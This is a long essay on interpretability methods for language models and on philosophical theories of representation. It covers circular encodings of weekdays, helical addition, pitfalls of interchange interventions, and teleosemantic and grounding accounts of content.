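Guessing would give about 7 and 12 correct answers, so GPT-2 can't do the task even though it has the circles. Finding a circle in a model is therefore no evidence that the model uses it to calculate.

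For Mistral and Llama, the researchers took the five directions in which the states at the day's token varied most and fitted a linear map from these to a circle. They then set the state's position in the circle's plane to the ideal point for a different day, which they calculated from the day's number instead of copying a state from another run. They replaced the rest of the state with its average over all prompts, so that at that token only the position in the plane contained information about which day to use.

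In the early layers, this changed the scores of the possible answers almost as much as replacing the whole state did. It usually had more effect than replacing all five directions. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token. When the researchers moved Mistral's state to points inside and outside the circle, the answer depended on the point's angle.

Some of a fitted plane's success might come from the fitting itself. Engels and colleagues therefore also tested a plane they had found with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks states down into a few recurring directions. At layer 8 of Mistral, interventions in this plane favoured the new answer by an average score of 2.01, compared with 2.58 for the plane fitted to the calendar. At layer 6, interventions in the autoencoder's plane still scored 2.32, while those in the plane fitted at layer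 8 had almost no effect.

These results are good evidence that both models read the starting day from the circle. They are weaker evidence about how the models add days to it, since a model could instead use the angle to look up the answer in a table. The researchers reported average changes in score, not how often the models gave the predicted day.

### Adding numbers on a helix

The evidence for the operation itself is better in ordinary addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 percent right. The researchers described the state for a number a by nine quantities: a itself, and

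cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Each T gives a circle, and adding T to a number takes it once around that circle. Together with the straight line for a, the circles form what Kantamneni and Tegmark call a generalised helix.

Adding two numbers then means adding angles, as on a clock. For 27 + 64, the circle with T = 10 has 27 at seven tenths of a turn and 64 at four tenths. The sum is eleven tenths, which is the same position as one tenth, so the last digit is 1. On the circle with T = 100, the sum is 91 hundredths of a turn. A network can calculate the new coordinates from the old ones, because

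cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,

and a similar formula holds for the sine.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tested whether GPT-J uses a helix to represent the first number, a, in the sum a + b. The paper gave the model a sum with a different first number, replaced the model's state at that number with the helix fitted for a, and measured how much the score of the answer a + b rose. It repeated this with the real state for a and with other descriptions of the same size as the helix. The largest rise at any layer was 8.34 for the real state, 7.21 for the helix, 6.13 for the nine directions with the most variation, and 3.09 for a polynomial in a. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect, so a helix can't fit every order equally well. Removing the helix from the state damaged addition about as much as removing the whole state.

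Within GPT-J, attention heads in layers 9 to 14 mostly copied the two helices to the last token. Feed-forward networks in layers 14 to 18 combined them into a helix for the sum, and later ones turned that helix into scores for possible answers. Twenty of the model's 448 attention heads accounted for 84 percent of the heads' total effect. At some layers, a helix for a + b with nine quantities described the last token's state better than the 27 directions with the most variation did.

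This covers an encoding, an operation and a result, which is more than the experiments on days establish. The detailed account applies only to GPT-J, and the interventions used only sums the model got right. For dividing by 5 and multiplying by 1.5, the helix also did worse than the nine general directions, so GPT-J's states for numbers probably have structure that the helix doesn't capture. Nikankin and colleagues had earlier attributed arithmetic in the same three models to many separate rules of thumb in individual neurons.

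### A map that aligns any network

In both sets of experiments the maps were linear and had few dimensions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens when the alignment can use any one-to-one map, however complicated. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that performs the task, under five assumptions:

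1. The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as all finite texts can.
2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different states.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some state that leads to it with no tie.
4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order of layers, to give each variable one, with at least one to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer to every input.

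The proof constructs the map one layer at a time, as the 49 prompts about days illustrate. If we number the days from 0 to 6 and the durations from 1 to 7, we can give each prompt the code 7 × day + duration. "Two days from Monday" has code 2, and "three days from Friday" has code 31. The map recodes a layer's state so that every new coordinate contains the prompt's full code. With two coordinates, one for the starting day and one spare, the states for these prompts become (2, 2) and (31, 31). A decoding map can then look up Friday from the 31, regardless of how the network processed the day.

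Copying the first coordinate from source to base gives (31, 2). No prompt produces this pair, so the map can send it back to any unused state of the network. The proof uses one that makes the network answer "Sunday". It does the same for every other mixed pair, with a different state each time, so the map stays one-to-one. There are always enough states, because a state that clearly favours "Sunday" can be changed slightly in infinitely many ways without changing the answer. The argument also works with infinitely many inputs, since no numbered list can include all the real numbers.

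All the swaps now succeed, even though the network may not do anything like counting from a day. The calculation happens in constructing the map, as with Chalmers's machine that always answers 0.

The assumptions describe an idealised network. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the second assumption, but only if their numbers have unlimited precision. The third can fail in language models with too few dimensions to make each token the most probable one. These gaps matter less because the result also holds in practice.

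### Networks that pass without the ability

Sutter and colleagues trained maps to test whether such alignments occur in practice. Their small network had three layers and compared four vectors in the same pattern as the network with four bits. Non-linear maps were nearly perfect in all three layers. Linear maps aligned the network well with two of the three candidate algorithms in the first two layers but much less well in the third layer. This difference between layers depended on the choice of map, so it may not mean that the third layer stores the variables differently. The most complex map reached an IIA above 80 percent even when the network had random, untrained weights.

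They also used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. A typical prompt was "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", and the correct next word is "Juana". The supposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two larger models learned the task, but non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size. The alignment was perfect for every model when its weights were random.

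The largest model began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most complex map had nearly perfect IIA from before the first step until the end of training. The IIA of linear maps rose roughly with the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

A random network passes the test because its states still differ from prompt to prompt, and for each answer there are some states that lead to it. The map learns to tell the prompts apart by their states and to produce a state that leads to the required answer. So a powerful map can reach a high IIA even when the model has learned nothing about the task.

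### Limiting the map

The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps, and the results for Pythia support it. Sutter and colleagues also find this restriction intuitively appealing, but say they cannot justify the intuition formally. Using only linear maps means assuming that the model stores its variables linearly, so the test will miss any variable stored in a curved form. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

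Another option is to allow complex maps but penalize their complexity. Researchers have also proposed this for probes, but haven't agreed on how much accuracy should justify a given amount of complexity. Extreme cases are still clear, because a map longer than a table of the right answers explains nothing about how the model finds them. The map constructed for the seven days needs an entry for each of 2,352 mixed pairs, while the table needs only 49.

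The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn the map from a sample of cases, or that a learned map will work on new ones. Sutter and colleagues found that IIA was nearly perfect on new sentences with familiar names, but low when the names used for testing were different from those used for training. A tester therefore has to choose new cases that differ in whatever a map could have memorised, which for days means new durations and sentence forms.

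Testing the same kind of map on an untrained copy of the model shows how much of the score comes from the map itself, much as random labels do for probes. If the map scores 80 percent on the untrained copy and 95 percent on the trained model, training accounts for about 15 points. For the non-linear maps on Pythia, this difference would be zero. I would give the most weight to this comparison and to unfamiliar test cases, since neither requires a prior theory of how models store information.

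### Swaps that open an unused path

Linear maps can also mislead in a trained model. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues (2024) described an "interpretability illusion" that needs only two directions. Suppose the first coordinate of a state is −1 for one kind of input and 1 for the other, but no later part of the model uses it. A nonzero second coordinate would change the answer, but it is 0 for every input. The base state is (−1, 0) and the source state is (1, 0). Replacing the base state's component along the diagonal between the two coordinates with the source state's component gives (0, 1). The second coordinate is now nonzero, so the answer changes as if the diagonal had contained the variable.

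Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that a swap is not necessarily an illusion just because it uses a direction that later layers ignore. A real variable's direction need not be perpendicular to everything those layers ignore, so a genuine swap can also change some ignored components. They added that whether a swap counts as an illusion depends on how one defines a cause. Atticus Geiger was a co-author of both papers.

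The reply leaves open how to recognise a bad alignment. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, propose a different criterion, which is whether the alignment joins two directions that have no causal connection in the model. Their example is a rule that no English speaker follows, on which a man takes the verb "is" and a woman takes "are". Let g be −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and let n determine the verb, with negative values for "is" and positive ones for "are". Both subjects are singular, so their states are (−1, −1) and (1, −1). Now recode every state (g, n) as (g, n − 2g):

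- The man's state becomes (−1, 1), and the woman's becomes (1, −3).
- Copying the first number from the woman's state into the man's gives (1, 1).
- Undoing the recoding gives g = 1 and n = 1 + 2 = 3, so the model continues with "are".

The recoding is linear and invertible, and n is a direction that the model uses for real plurals. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. In the model Pythia-1b, a trained map linked a subject's gender to the number of the verb.

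The same thing can happen with a plausible rule. An earlier benchmark suggested that models add two-digit numbers with a variable for carrying the one. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 has a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 does not, so swapping the variable from the second sum into the first should give 81. For Llama 3.1 8B, rotations alone could not align this variable, but a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates could. Removing those two dimensions from the state lowered the model's accuracy on addition from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1.

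The model therefore hardly depends on the supposed carry variable, although it might partly compensate for the loss. Kantamneni and Tegmark's account would explain this, because adding angles on the circle with T = 100 gives 91 without a separate carry.

Plotting the model's answer for every point of the swapped plane also helps detect such cases. For real subject-verb agreement in number, the unaltered states lay in the regions that produced their own verb forms. For the invented rule and the carry, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the one that changed the answer. The circles of days are probably less open to this objection, because at many layers they lie along the two directions in which the states for days vary most.

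### Several algorithms for one network

Even a sound alignment may not be the only one. Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) showed that several algorithms can align with the same network, and that one algorithm can align with different parts of it. Some of these differences are harmless. For example, counting forward two days from Monday gives the same day as counting back five. A vector that encodes "two forward" also encodes "five back", because each determines the other, so no swap can separate the two descriptions. Other differences are substantial, such as whether a model rotates a circle or looks up a table.

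Joshi and colleagues recommend claiming only what all the remaining hypotheses have in common. Which hypotheses remain depends on the interventions available. They give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised, which look and weigh the same until someone brings a magnet. If overwriting a state makes a model refuse a request, the result supports a claim about that intervention under the conditions tested. It does not establish that the state is the model's only mechanism for refusal, or that the intervention will work on new kinds of prompts.

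Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two models share an algorithm, without naming the algorithm. They make variants of each model by altering components that don't affect the task. They then check whether a model's states resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model. If not, the two models count as equivalent.

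To check the method, they wrote six programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four of the programs sorted the list and two counted its entries. They made 100 network versions of each program and compared them on a score where 1 means indistinguishable. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. On the task with two names, the score was 0.73 among GPT-2 models, 0.92 among Pythia models, and 0.13 between the two families.

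This can show that two models that give equally good answers work differently, which addresses part of Méloux's objection. It does not supply the missing interpretation, because two models could share an algorithm while nobody knows what its variables stand for. The method also requires a list of the components that matter for the task.

### What a tester should report

Researchers have no agreed standard for these tests. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, propose a common framework for evaluating claims about the insides of models. The failures of particular alignments already suggest what a report on the seven days should contain:

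- the algorithm, layer, token and number of swapped dimensions, with a statement of which choices the tester made before seeing any results
- at least one rival algorithm, and the score on swaps for which the two predict different answers
- the model's accuracy without any swap, and the score that a part with no effect would get on the same pairs
- the class of maps, with scores for a simpler class and a more complex one
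- the score of an equally complex map on an untrained copy of the model, and on a version of the task with the days in a scrambled order
- the score on durations and sentence forms that the search for the map did not include
- the effect of removing the swapped part, compared with removing random parts of the same size
- how far the altered states lie from states that the model produces by itself, and which answer each region of the swapped plane produces

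## Use by the system and the possibility of error

A well-controlled swap can establish that a model's answer depends on a particular vector. But many things affect what a system does without representing anything, such as water in a car's fuel. Many philosophers therefore also require that the system use the vector as a stand-in for the thing it represents, and that the vector be capable of misrepresenting that thing.

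### A representation's job

Anyone who calls an internal state a representation has to explain how it functions as one. The philosopher William Ramsey calls this the job description challenge in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), where he applies it to theories of the mind. A doctor who said that kidneys use representations to filter blood would face the same challenge, because we could know everything about the kidney's tubes and hormones and still not know why any of them counted as a representation.

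According to Morgan, Ramsey takes three features of ordinary representations as a guide: they are about something, they can misrepresent it, and their content matters to their effects. For example, whether someone says hello to a stranger can depend on whether they take the stranger for a friend or an enemy. Maps and words have all three features because people read them. A state inside a brain or a computer has no reader, so a theory has to explain these features mechanically.

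Ramsey thinks most neural network theories fail to do this. They describe receptors, states that respond reliably to something outside and then trigger the next step, much as a doorbell button does. Ramsey compares calling these states representations to keeping the celestial spheres in astronomy. Copernicus and others kept the spheres even after he proposed that the Earth turns, which meant that nothing had to carry the stars around it.

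Ramsey does accept internal models as representations. An internal model shares the structure of something outside the system, and the system works on the model in place of that thing. Several philosophers have replied that neural networks contain internal models too, because the distances between a trained network's states often mirror similarities between the categories it has learned. Morgan objects on more basic grounds, arguing that once we define receptors and internal models precisely, everything that meets one definition also meets the other.

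### Place cells

Much of the debate about use concerns place cells, neurons in the rat's hippocampus that each fire when the rat is in a particular spot, such as the top right corner of a box. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, points out that this firing alone does not give the rat a map. A rat could learn to press a lever in that corner by connecting the corner's cell with the lever, without using any relation between that cell and the others.

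The cells are map-like because those for neighbouring places tend to activate each other, even while the rat is resting. Before the rat sets off for food, they often fire in a sequence that matches the route it is about to take. In Shea's simplified account, the brain runs through several sequences that end at the food and picks the shortest. If one route activates 6 cells in turn and another activates 9, the rat takes the route with 6. The shortest sequence indicates the shortest route only because cells that activate each other correspond to places that are close together.

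Shea calls a correspondence exploitable if the system's processing responds to the relation between the vehicles and the matching relation in the world matters to the system's task. The system exploits the correspondence if that correspondence also helps explain the system's success, much as in Gallistel's functioning homomorphism.

The alarm calls of vervet monkeys do not meet this standard. The monkeys have different calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards higher than snakes, so we can define a relation among the calls that mirrors height. But a monkey relies on the link between each call and its predator and does not compare the calls with one another, so the relation among them represents nothing.

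Williams gives two examples of matches that fall short of representation. Slight differences in colour between neurons might mirror something in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to them. Distances between states of a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids, but asteroids make no difference to whether the frog succeeds. GPT-2's circle of weekdays also falls short, at least for counting days, because the model can't do that task.

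There is better evidence that some models respond to relations between vectors. Williams describes a study in which Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) asked a language model for the capital of Poland. Some of its layers added a particular vector to the state, without which the output would have been "Poland" instead of "Warsaw". Adding the same vector in other prompts changed "China" to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu", but it had no effect in 37 percent of cases. Williams suggests, more speculatively, that the model computes the difference between a country and its capital from an example in the prompt and then applies it to the new country.

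Even the rat's map is open to dispute. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp, in *Organization and Structure in the Service of Systematicity*, asks when using a structural correspondence amounts to having a map. Shea agreed in reply that the case needs more detail about how the rat uses its place cells. Artiga (2026) doubts that structural representation can play the theoretical role that recent work gives it.

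### Success that depends on the match

Accounts based on structure differ in detail, but Williams quotes a summary by Lee and Calder (2023) of what most of them require:

1. The system undertakes a task, such as finding its way to a particular place.
2. The outcome depends on a mechanism, and part of that mechanism has a structure that resembles things relevant to the task.
3. Success depends on how close the resemblance is.

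If the third condition holds, making the resemblance worse should make the system perform worse. Williams reports that Chen and colleagues (2023) tested something similar. They trained probes to read a city's latitude and longitude from the states of two language models, then pushed the states towards or away from the city's true position. Pushing them away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while pushing them closer helped only a little, perhaps because the models were already near their best.

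This is evidence that the match matters, but Chen and colleagues tested only one match. The states might also match how often place names occur together in text. Williams proposes improving each match separately to see which helps more. This is possible because the two sometimes differ. For example, "Australia" may well occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", even though Canberra is the capital.

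### Information that a system can use

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives an account that does not start from structure. It lists four conditions that are together sufficient for a state to represent something, and leaves open whether all four are necessary.

- **Information:** The state carries information about the thing.
- **Exploitability:** The system can use that information to guide behaviour related to the thing.
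- **Behaviour:** Using the information enables robust behaviour of this kind, meaning behaviour that would survive small changes in the circumstances.
- **Role:** The state is part of the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

Information here means mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R).

H(z) is the uncertainty about the feature z, and H(z | R) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the state R. If all seven days are equally likely, the uncertainty about the day is log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits. A state that records only whether the day falls on a weekend carries 0.86 bits about the day, so it meets the information condition, but it can't support counting from one day to the next.

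Yetman illustrates the other conditions with a map of Toronto. Someone who can use the map only to soak up spilled milk cannot exploit its information about streets. The map also carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but it plays no part in any behaviour to do with ink, so it doesn't represent the ink.

The behaviour condition helps separate representation from memorised answers. Li and colleagues (2023) trained a model on transcripts of the board game Othello, leaving out a quarter of the possible games. In tests on ordinary games, 99.98 percent of the model's moves were legal, which a table of memorised games could not have achieved. This result is weaker evidence about what the model represents, since the Othello models that Vafa and colleagues tested tended to treat different boards alike if they had the same legal moves.

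### A horse on a dark night

A system can use a state successfully most of the time and still sometimes go wrong. Suppose a state in someone's brain usually occurs when they see a dog, but one dark night a horse causes it. We would naturally say that the state represented a dog and was mistaken. But if a state represents whatever causes it, or whatever it carries information about, then this state also represents horses on dark nights. Its content is "dog or horse on a dark night", so it was correct on this occasion. We could add every other mistake to the content in the same way, and the state would never be wrong.

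Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because the content becomes a list joined by "or". Landau and Keren describe a related difficulty. The causal path from a dog to the brain also includes the light the dog reflects and the image on the retina, so causation alone does not single out the dog as the thing represented.

Suppose a language model goes into its "Tuesday" state when it reads "Tuesday", and also when it reads "Thusday", a misspelling of "Thursday". The state might represent Tuesday and be wrong when the model reads "Thusday", or it might represent "Tuesday or a misspelled Thursday" and be right in both cases. A probe wouldn't show which, even if it detected the state perfectly.

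The online dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* points out that the possibility of error matters in practice. To find a model's vector for horses, researchers often look for one that is active if and only if horses are involved. But the right vector may also become active by mistake, for instance in response to a cow at night, and the researchers would then either reject it or conclude that it has two meanings.

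### What a state is for

Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske responded to the problem by tying content to function, an approach philosophers call teleosemantics. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped earlier animals survive and so explains why animals have hearts. A heart that has stopped still has this function but fails to perform it. Similarly, a state can have the function of indicating dogs because states of that kind helped animals respond to dogs. When a horse triggers the state, the state still has that function, so it misrepresents the horse as a dog.

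History can favour one description of what an animal represents over another that fits the same events. Frogs snap at small black flying things, and Williams, following Shea, notes that the habit survived because those things were usually flies, or at least nutritious. A frog that catches something without nutritional value has therefore failed. This rules out "small black thing" as what the frog represents, but it doesn't settle whether the frog represents "fly" or "food".

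If having a function were enough, too many things might also count as representations. Millikan holds that a flow of adrenaline represents situations that call for effort, because its function is to prepare the body for them. Kim Sterelny worried that saliva would then represent food. According to Morgan, Ramsey thinks this problem arises because Millikan explains what content a representation has, but not which states are representations. If Ramsey is right, teleosemantics needs a separate condition on how the system uses a state.

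### Systems without a past

Donald Davidson's Swampman is the best-known objection to teleosemantics. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces a molecule-for-molecule copy of a human being. Swampman would talk and act just like the original. But it has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so on Millikan's view its states have no functions and therefore no content. Critics find it hard to believe that the states of one brain could have content while those of an identical brain have none.

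Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no content at first, but argues that they soon acquire it. To see why, suppose a simple robot moves along a line to a charging point at 10 metres. It records its position as r, subtracts r from 10, and drives until the difference is zero. If a fault makes r 3 metres too high, the robot stops at 7 metres and fails to recharge because r misrepresents its position.

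Suppose an earthquake in a workshop happens to assemble an identical robot, and a random jolt changes its target from 10 to 7. If the robot stops at 7, it is unclear whether it has failed to reach 10 or succeeded in reaching 7, because nothing has yet made either place its goal. If it had already recharged at 10 a few times, those recharges would help explain why it was still running, and stopping at 7 would be a failure.

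Shea therefore ties content to task functions. An outcome is a task function if the system produces it robustly and some process has stabilised it. The process can be natural selection, learning from feedback or, for an organism, a contribution to its own survival. Deliberate design can also supply a task function, but it relies on the designer's intentions, which already have content, so it can't explain where content originates. Shea bases task functions only on a system's history because too many outcomes might prove useful in the future, and because a future benefit can't explain why a system behaves as it does now.

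A language model could have a swamp version too. Suppose a random number generator happened to produce Llama's exact weights. This copy would answer every question as Llama does, but it would never have been trained. If its weights stayed fixed while people used it, it would not learn from their reactions either. Its states might then never acquire content, unless people's decision to keep using the model counted as a kind of selection. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, notes that less successful models quickly fall out of use. An ordinary copy of Llama doesn't raise this problem, because its weights come from Llama's training.

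A reader commenting on the dialogue about interpretability proposes a standard of error that does not depend on the system's history. A "horse" state that responds to a cow at night is mistaken if it leads to bad predictions, for example about what a flashlight will reveal. If the system assigns equal probability to brown fur and to black and white spots, "horse or cow at night" may describe the state accurately. If it confidently predicts a horse, it is wrong. However, the prediction of brown fur is itself a state that needs a content. Language models partly avoid this problem, because the next token either matches the prediction or does not. By this standard, even the accidental copy of Llama could make mistakes.

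### What training is for

Trained models have a history of feedback, so Shea's account can apply to them. Williams concludes that the first stage of training, next-token prediction, stabilises a disposition to produce probable continuations. A vector's function would then be whatever it contributed to better predictions. If the order of the weekdays around the circle helped the model continue texts about dates, keeping the days in order would be part of the circle's function.

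One objection is that a model trained this way is never wrong by the standard of its training when it produces a false sentence. If writers of a certain kind of text often claim that the Earth is flat, a model that continues such a text with "flat" has predicted well. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków but hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" is wrong about the capital but has given the most probable next word.

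The objection is right about the output, but a state inside the model can still be wrong. Suppose the model is given "Today is Thusday, so tomorrow is" and goes into its "Tuesday" state. It assigns a high probability to "Wednesday" and only 2 percent to "Friday", the actual next word. The training loss for a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to it, so the loss here is 3.9. With the right day in its state, the model might have assigned "Friday" 90 percent, for a loss of 0.1. The "Tuesday" state was therefore a mistake by the standard of prediction itself.

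A false output can also come from an accurate state. Williams describes a model that has to write in the style of someone who knows little geography. It might start from a state that represents the correct capital and then produce a likely mistake instead. We therefore can't tell whether a model's internal state is accurate just from whether its output is true.

Many models go through a further stage of training in which people compare answers and a second network learns to predict their preferences. Williams argues that this gives a model the task of producing appropriate and true answers, because false answers are rejected for being false. But much the same objection applies, since the raters reward what they believe. If they all think that Warsaw is still the capital, the feedback will favour "Warsaw". Training that rewards only answers that a program has verified, as is possible for sums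 and dates, ties success more closely to being right.

Most current models go through several kinds of training, so one vector may have more than one function. Harding adds that it is unclear whether learning from examples within a prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged, can give a vector a function.

### Harding's three tests

Harding makes the conditions testable by experiment by treating the task as given. The tester chooses a point in the model. The part before that point turns a text into a state, and the part after it turns the state into an output. The states represent a property, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular, if they meet three criteria: they carry information about the property, the model uses that information for the task, and a state can misrepresent the property. Harding offers these criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as a definition.

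One can test for information by training a probe to predict the property from the states and measuring its average loss on new texts. Subtracting this loss from the uncertainty about the property, both in bits, gives a lower bound on the information the states contain about it.

Ablation tests whether a system uses information about a property by removing that information from a state. A good ablation makes the predictions of every plausible probe for the property less certain and leaves probes for other properties almost unchanged. A probe is plausible if later layers might read the state in a similar way. Such probes are usually linear and no larger than necessary. The states meet the criterion for use if the output then gets worse in the way expected from losing that information.

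Researchers can test for misrepresentation by changing what the state indicates. Inserting a false value should cause the corresponding mistake. If the model has already made a mistake, inserting the true value should improve the output. One of Harding's examples is the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room", which the model BERT might classify as ungrammatical because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. If changing the state so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun makes BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical, the state misrepresented the word.

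### A worked case

Suppose that a small model has to choose among "is", "are", "was" and "were", and that its state just before the verb has two numbers. The number n is normally 1 for a singular subject and −1 for a plural one, and t is 1 for the present tense and −1 for the past. Later layers choose number and tense independently, with

P(singular) = 1 / (1 + e^(−4.6n)) and P(present) = 1 / (1 + e^(−4.6t)).

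The tester tries a probe on 100 new sentences, half of them with singular subjects, so the uncertainty about number is 1 bit. The probe gives the right answer a probability of 98 percent in 95 sentences and 12 percent in the other five. Its average loss is

0.95 × (−log₂ 0.98) + 0.05 × (−log₂ 0.12) ≈ 0.18 bits,

so the states carry at least about 0.82 bits of information about the subject's number.

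The tester then changes the state and reads off the probability of each verb, in percent.

| Text and change | State (n, t) | is | are | was | were |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The man with the children", unchanged | (1, 1) | 98 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Same text, n ablated | (0, 1) | 49.5 | 49.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Same text, t changed by mistake | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 98 | 1 |
| Same text, error planted in n | (−1, 1) | 1 | 98 | 0 | 1 |
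| "The key to the cabinets", unchanged | (−0.5, 1) | 9 | 90 | 0 | 1 |
| Same text, n corrected | (1, 1) | 98 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Ablating n leaves the model unable to choose between "is" and "are" but hardly affects tense, so the model uses n for the verb's number. Changing t also makes the answer wrong, but the model then writes "was", which is still singular, so this result would be no evidence about number. If n is wrongly set to plural, the model writes "are" after "The man with the children" because later layers treat the subject as plural.

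"The key to the cabinets" is one of the five sentences on which the probe failed. The plural "cabinets" pushes n below zero, and the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is". Correcting n makes "is" more probable. By Harding's criterion, the original state misrepresented the subject as plural.

The disjunction problem remains, though. Suppose 20 of the 100 sentences have a noun between the subject and the verb that differs from the subject in number, and n has the wrong sign in five of these. Then n matches the subject's number in 95 sentences and the nearer noun's number in 85. It matches "the subject's number, or the nearer noun's in those five sentences" in all 100. If fit alone decides what n represents, then n represents this disjunction, and the model made no mistake about "key".

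The task rules out this content. English verbs agree with their subjects, so n pushed the model toward the right verb form when n matched the subject and toward the wrong one in the other five cases. Harding specifies the task in advance, which makes the tests possible but leaves open whether it is also the model's task.

### Where the tests fall short

Nobody can check every plausible probe or every other property, so Harding suggests training several probes for each property and treating them as a sample. Existing ablation methods are also imperfect. One, iterative null space projection, trains a linear probe, removes the directions the probe relies on, and repeats until no linear probe succeeds. This can disturb other properties that share those directions, and a nonlinear probe may still succeed afterwards. Harding proposes changing the state in small steps, with a penalty whenever the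 output of a probe for another property changes.

Swapping in a state from another text has a different weakness, because the model may have represented that text wrongly. If a tester tried to correct "The key to the cabinets" with the state from "The label on the bottles", and the model had made the same mistake there, the swap would change nothing. The tester would then wrongly conclude that n did not cause the error.

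### Accounts that ask for less

For some purposes, carrying information is enough for a state to count as a representation. This is Level 1 in Baker and colleagues' scheme, and people who build neural networks often call any internal state a representation. Landau and Keren consider this usage well suited to engineering and object only when someone uses it to draw conclusions about what a model's states are really about.

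Yetman requires that the system use a representation, but not that the representation could be wrong. Harding and Shea want misrepresentation to explain failure, but Yetman argues that the two are too loosely linked for that. A map of Toronto that has the highways right and everything else wrong still serves a driver on the highways, so an error need not cause failure. A driver who always holds an accurate map upside down will keep failing, even though the map contains no error. These cases don't show that a state could represent something without being able to misrepresent it, since the first map is wrong about most of the city. They do show that Harding's test would miss an error that makes no difference to the task.

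Rupert (2021), in a commentary on Shea's book, drops the requirement of a function. According to Shea (2022), Rupert objects that the book takes too narrow a view of what the cognitive sciences explain. Shea's account is designed to explain how systems succeed and fail at tasks, so it is less obviously suited to behaviour that serves no purpose.

Burnston, in *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience*, accepts functions but denies that each content has its own part of the brain. Many neurons respond to several things at once, and some information appears only in the pattern across a whole population. Language models are similar. The tests can still work if the vehicle is a direction or a pattern, but n would not be a separate number that someone could set to zero.

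Egan's deflationary account keeps talk of content but treats it as a gloss on the scientific theory proper, which describes the mathematical function that a mechanism computes. Theorists say that the mechanism represents edges or flies to connect the computation with the task they want to explain. If the same mechanism computed the same function in an ear instead of an eye, the gloss would change.

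Morgan objects to a similar idea in Ramsey's work. If the researcher's question determines what a rat's map represents, then the map represented nothing definite until scientists studied it. Egan can accept this consequence for the gloss, because the rat's brain was already computing the same function before anyone studied it.

Egan's view would not change any number in the worked case's table. But n would misrepresent the subject of "The key to the cabinets" only relative to an interest in agreement. A researcher studying how nearby nouns influence a model could describe the same state as an accurate record of "cabinets".

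## What connects a vector to things in the world

The commutation condition allows seven ways of matching the circle of weekday vectors to the days. The ordinary one puts Monday at the point (1, 0), and the other six rotate all the days around the circle. Something outside the circle has to determine which matching is right.

A model's inputs and outputs partly connect its vectors to things in the world. The tokenizer and the embedding table map the word "Monday" to (1, 0), and they map no other weekday's name there. If the vectors represent the seven words themselves, this leaves only one possible assignment of vectors to words.

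A distant community could write what looks like English but use a calendar that runs one day behind ours. On the day we call Tuesday, they would write "Monday" in their diaries and go back to work after the weekend. Their texts could match ours word for word, and a model trained on them in the same way would have the same vectors as ours. But their "Monday" names our Tuesday. As with Putnam's permutations, the text and everything a model computes from it fit both communities equally well. If a vector stands for our Monday at all, it must be because of how the text or the model is connected to the days.

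### The dictionary and the octopus

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this difficulty the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Many AI programs of the time stored knowledge as symbols and rearranged them using rules based only on the symbols' shapes. Harnad asked how such symbols could mean anything in themselves, and not just to the people reading them. He imagined someone who knows no language trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each entry would lead to more unfamiliar characters instead of to the things they stand for.

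Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that replacing symbols with vectors does not solve Harnad's grounding problem. A vector is less arbitrary than a symbol, because its position reflects how people use the word, but it still relates words only to other words. Harnad's solution was to link symbols to sensory representations, such as a stored image of a horse's shape. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that this connects one representation to another, which leaves unexplained what makes the image about horses.

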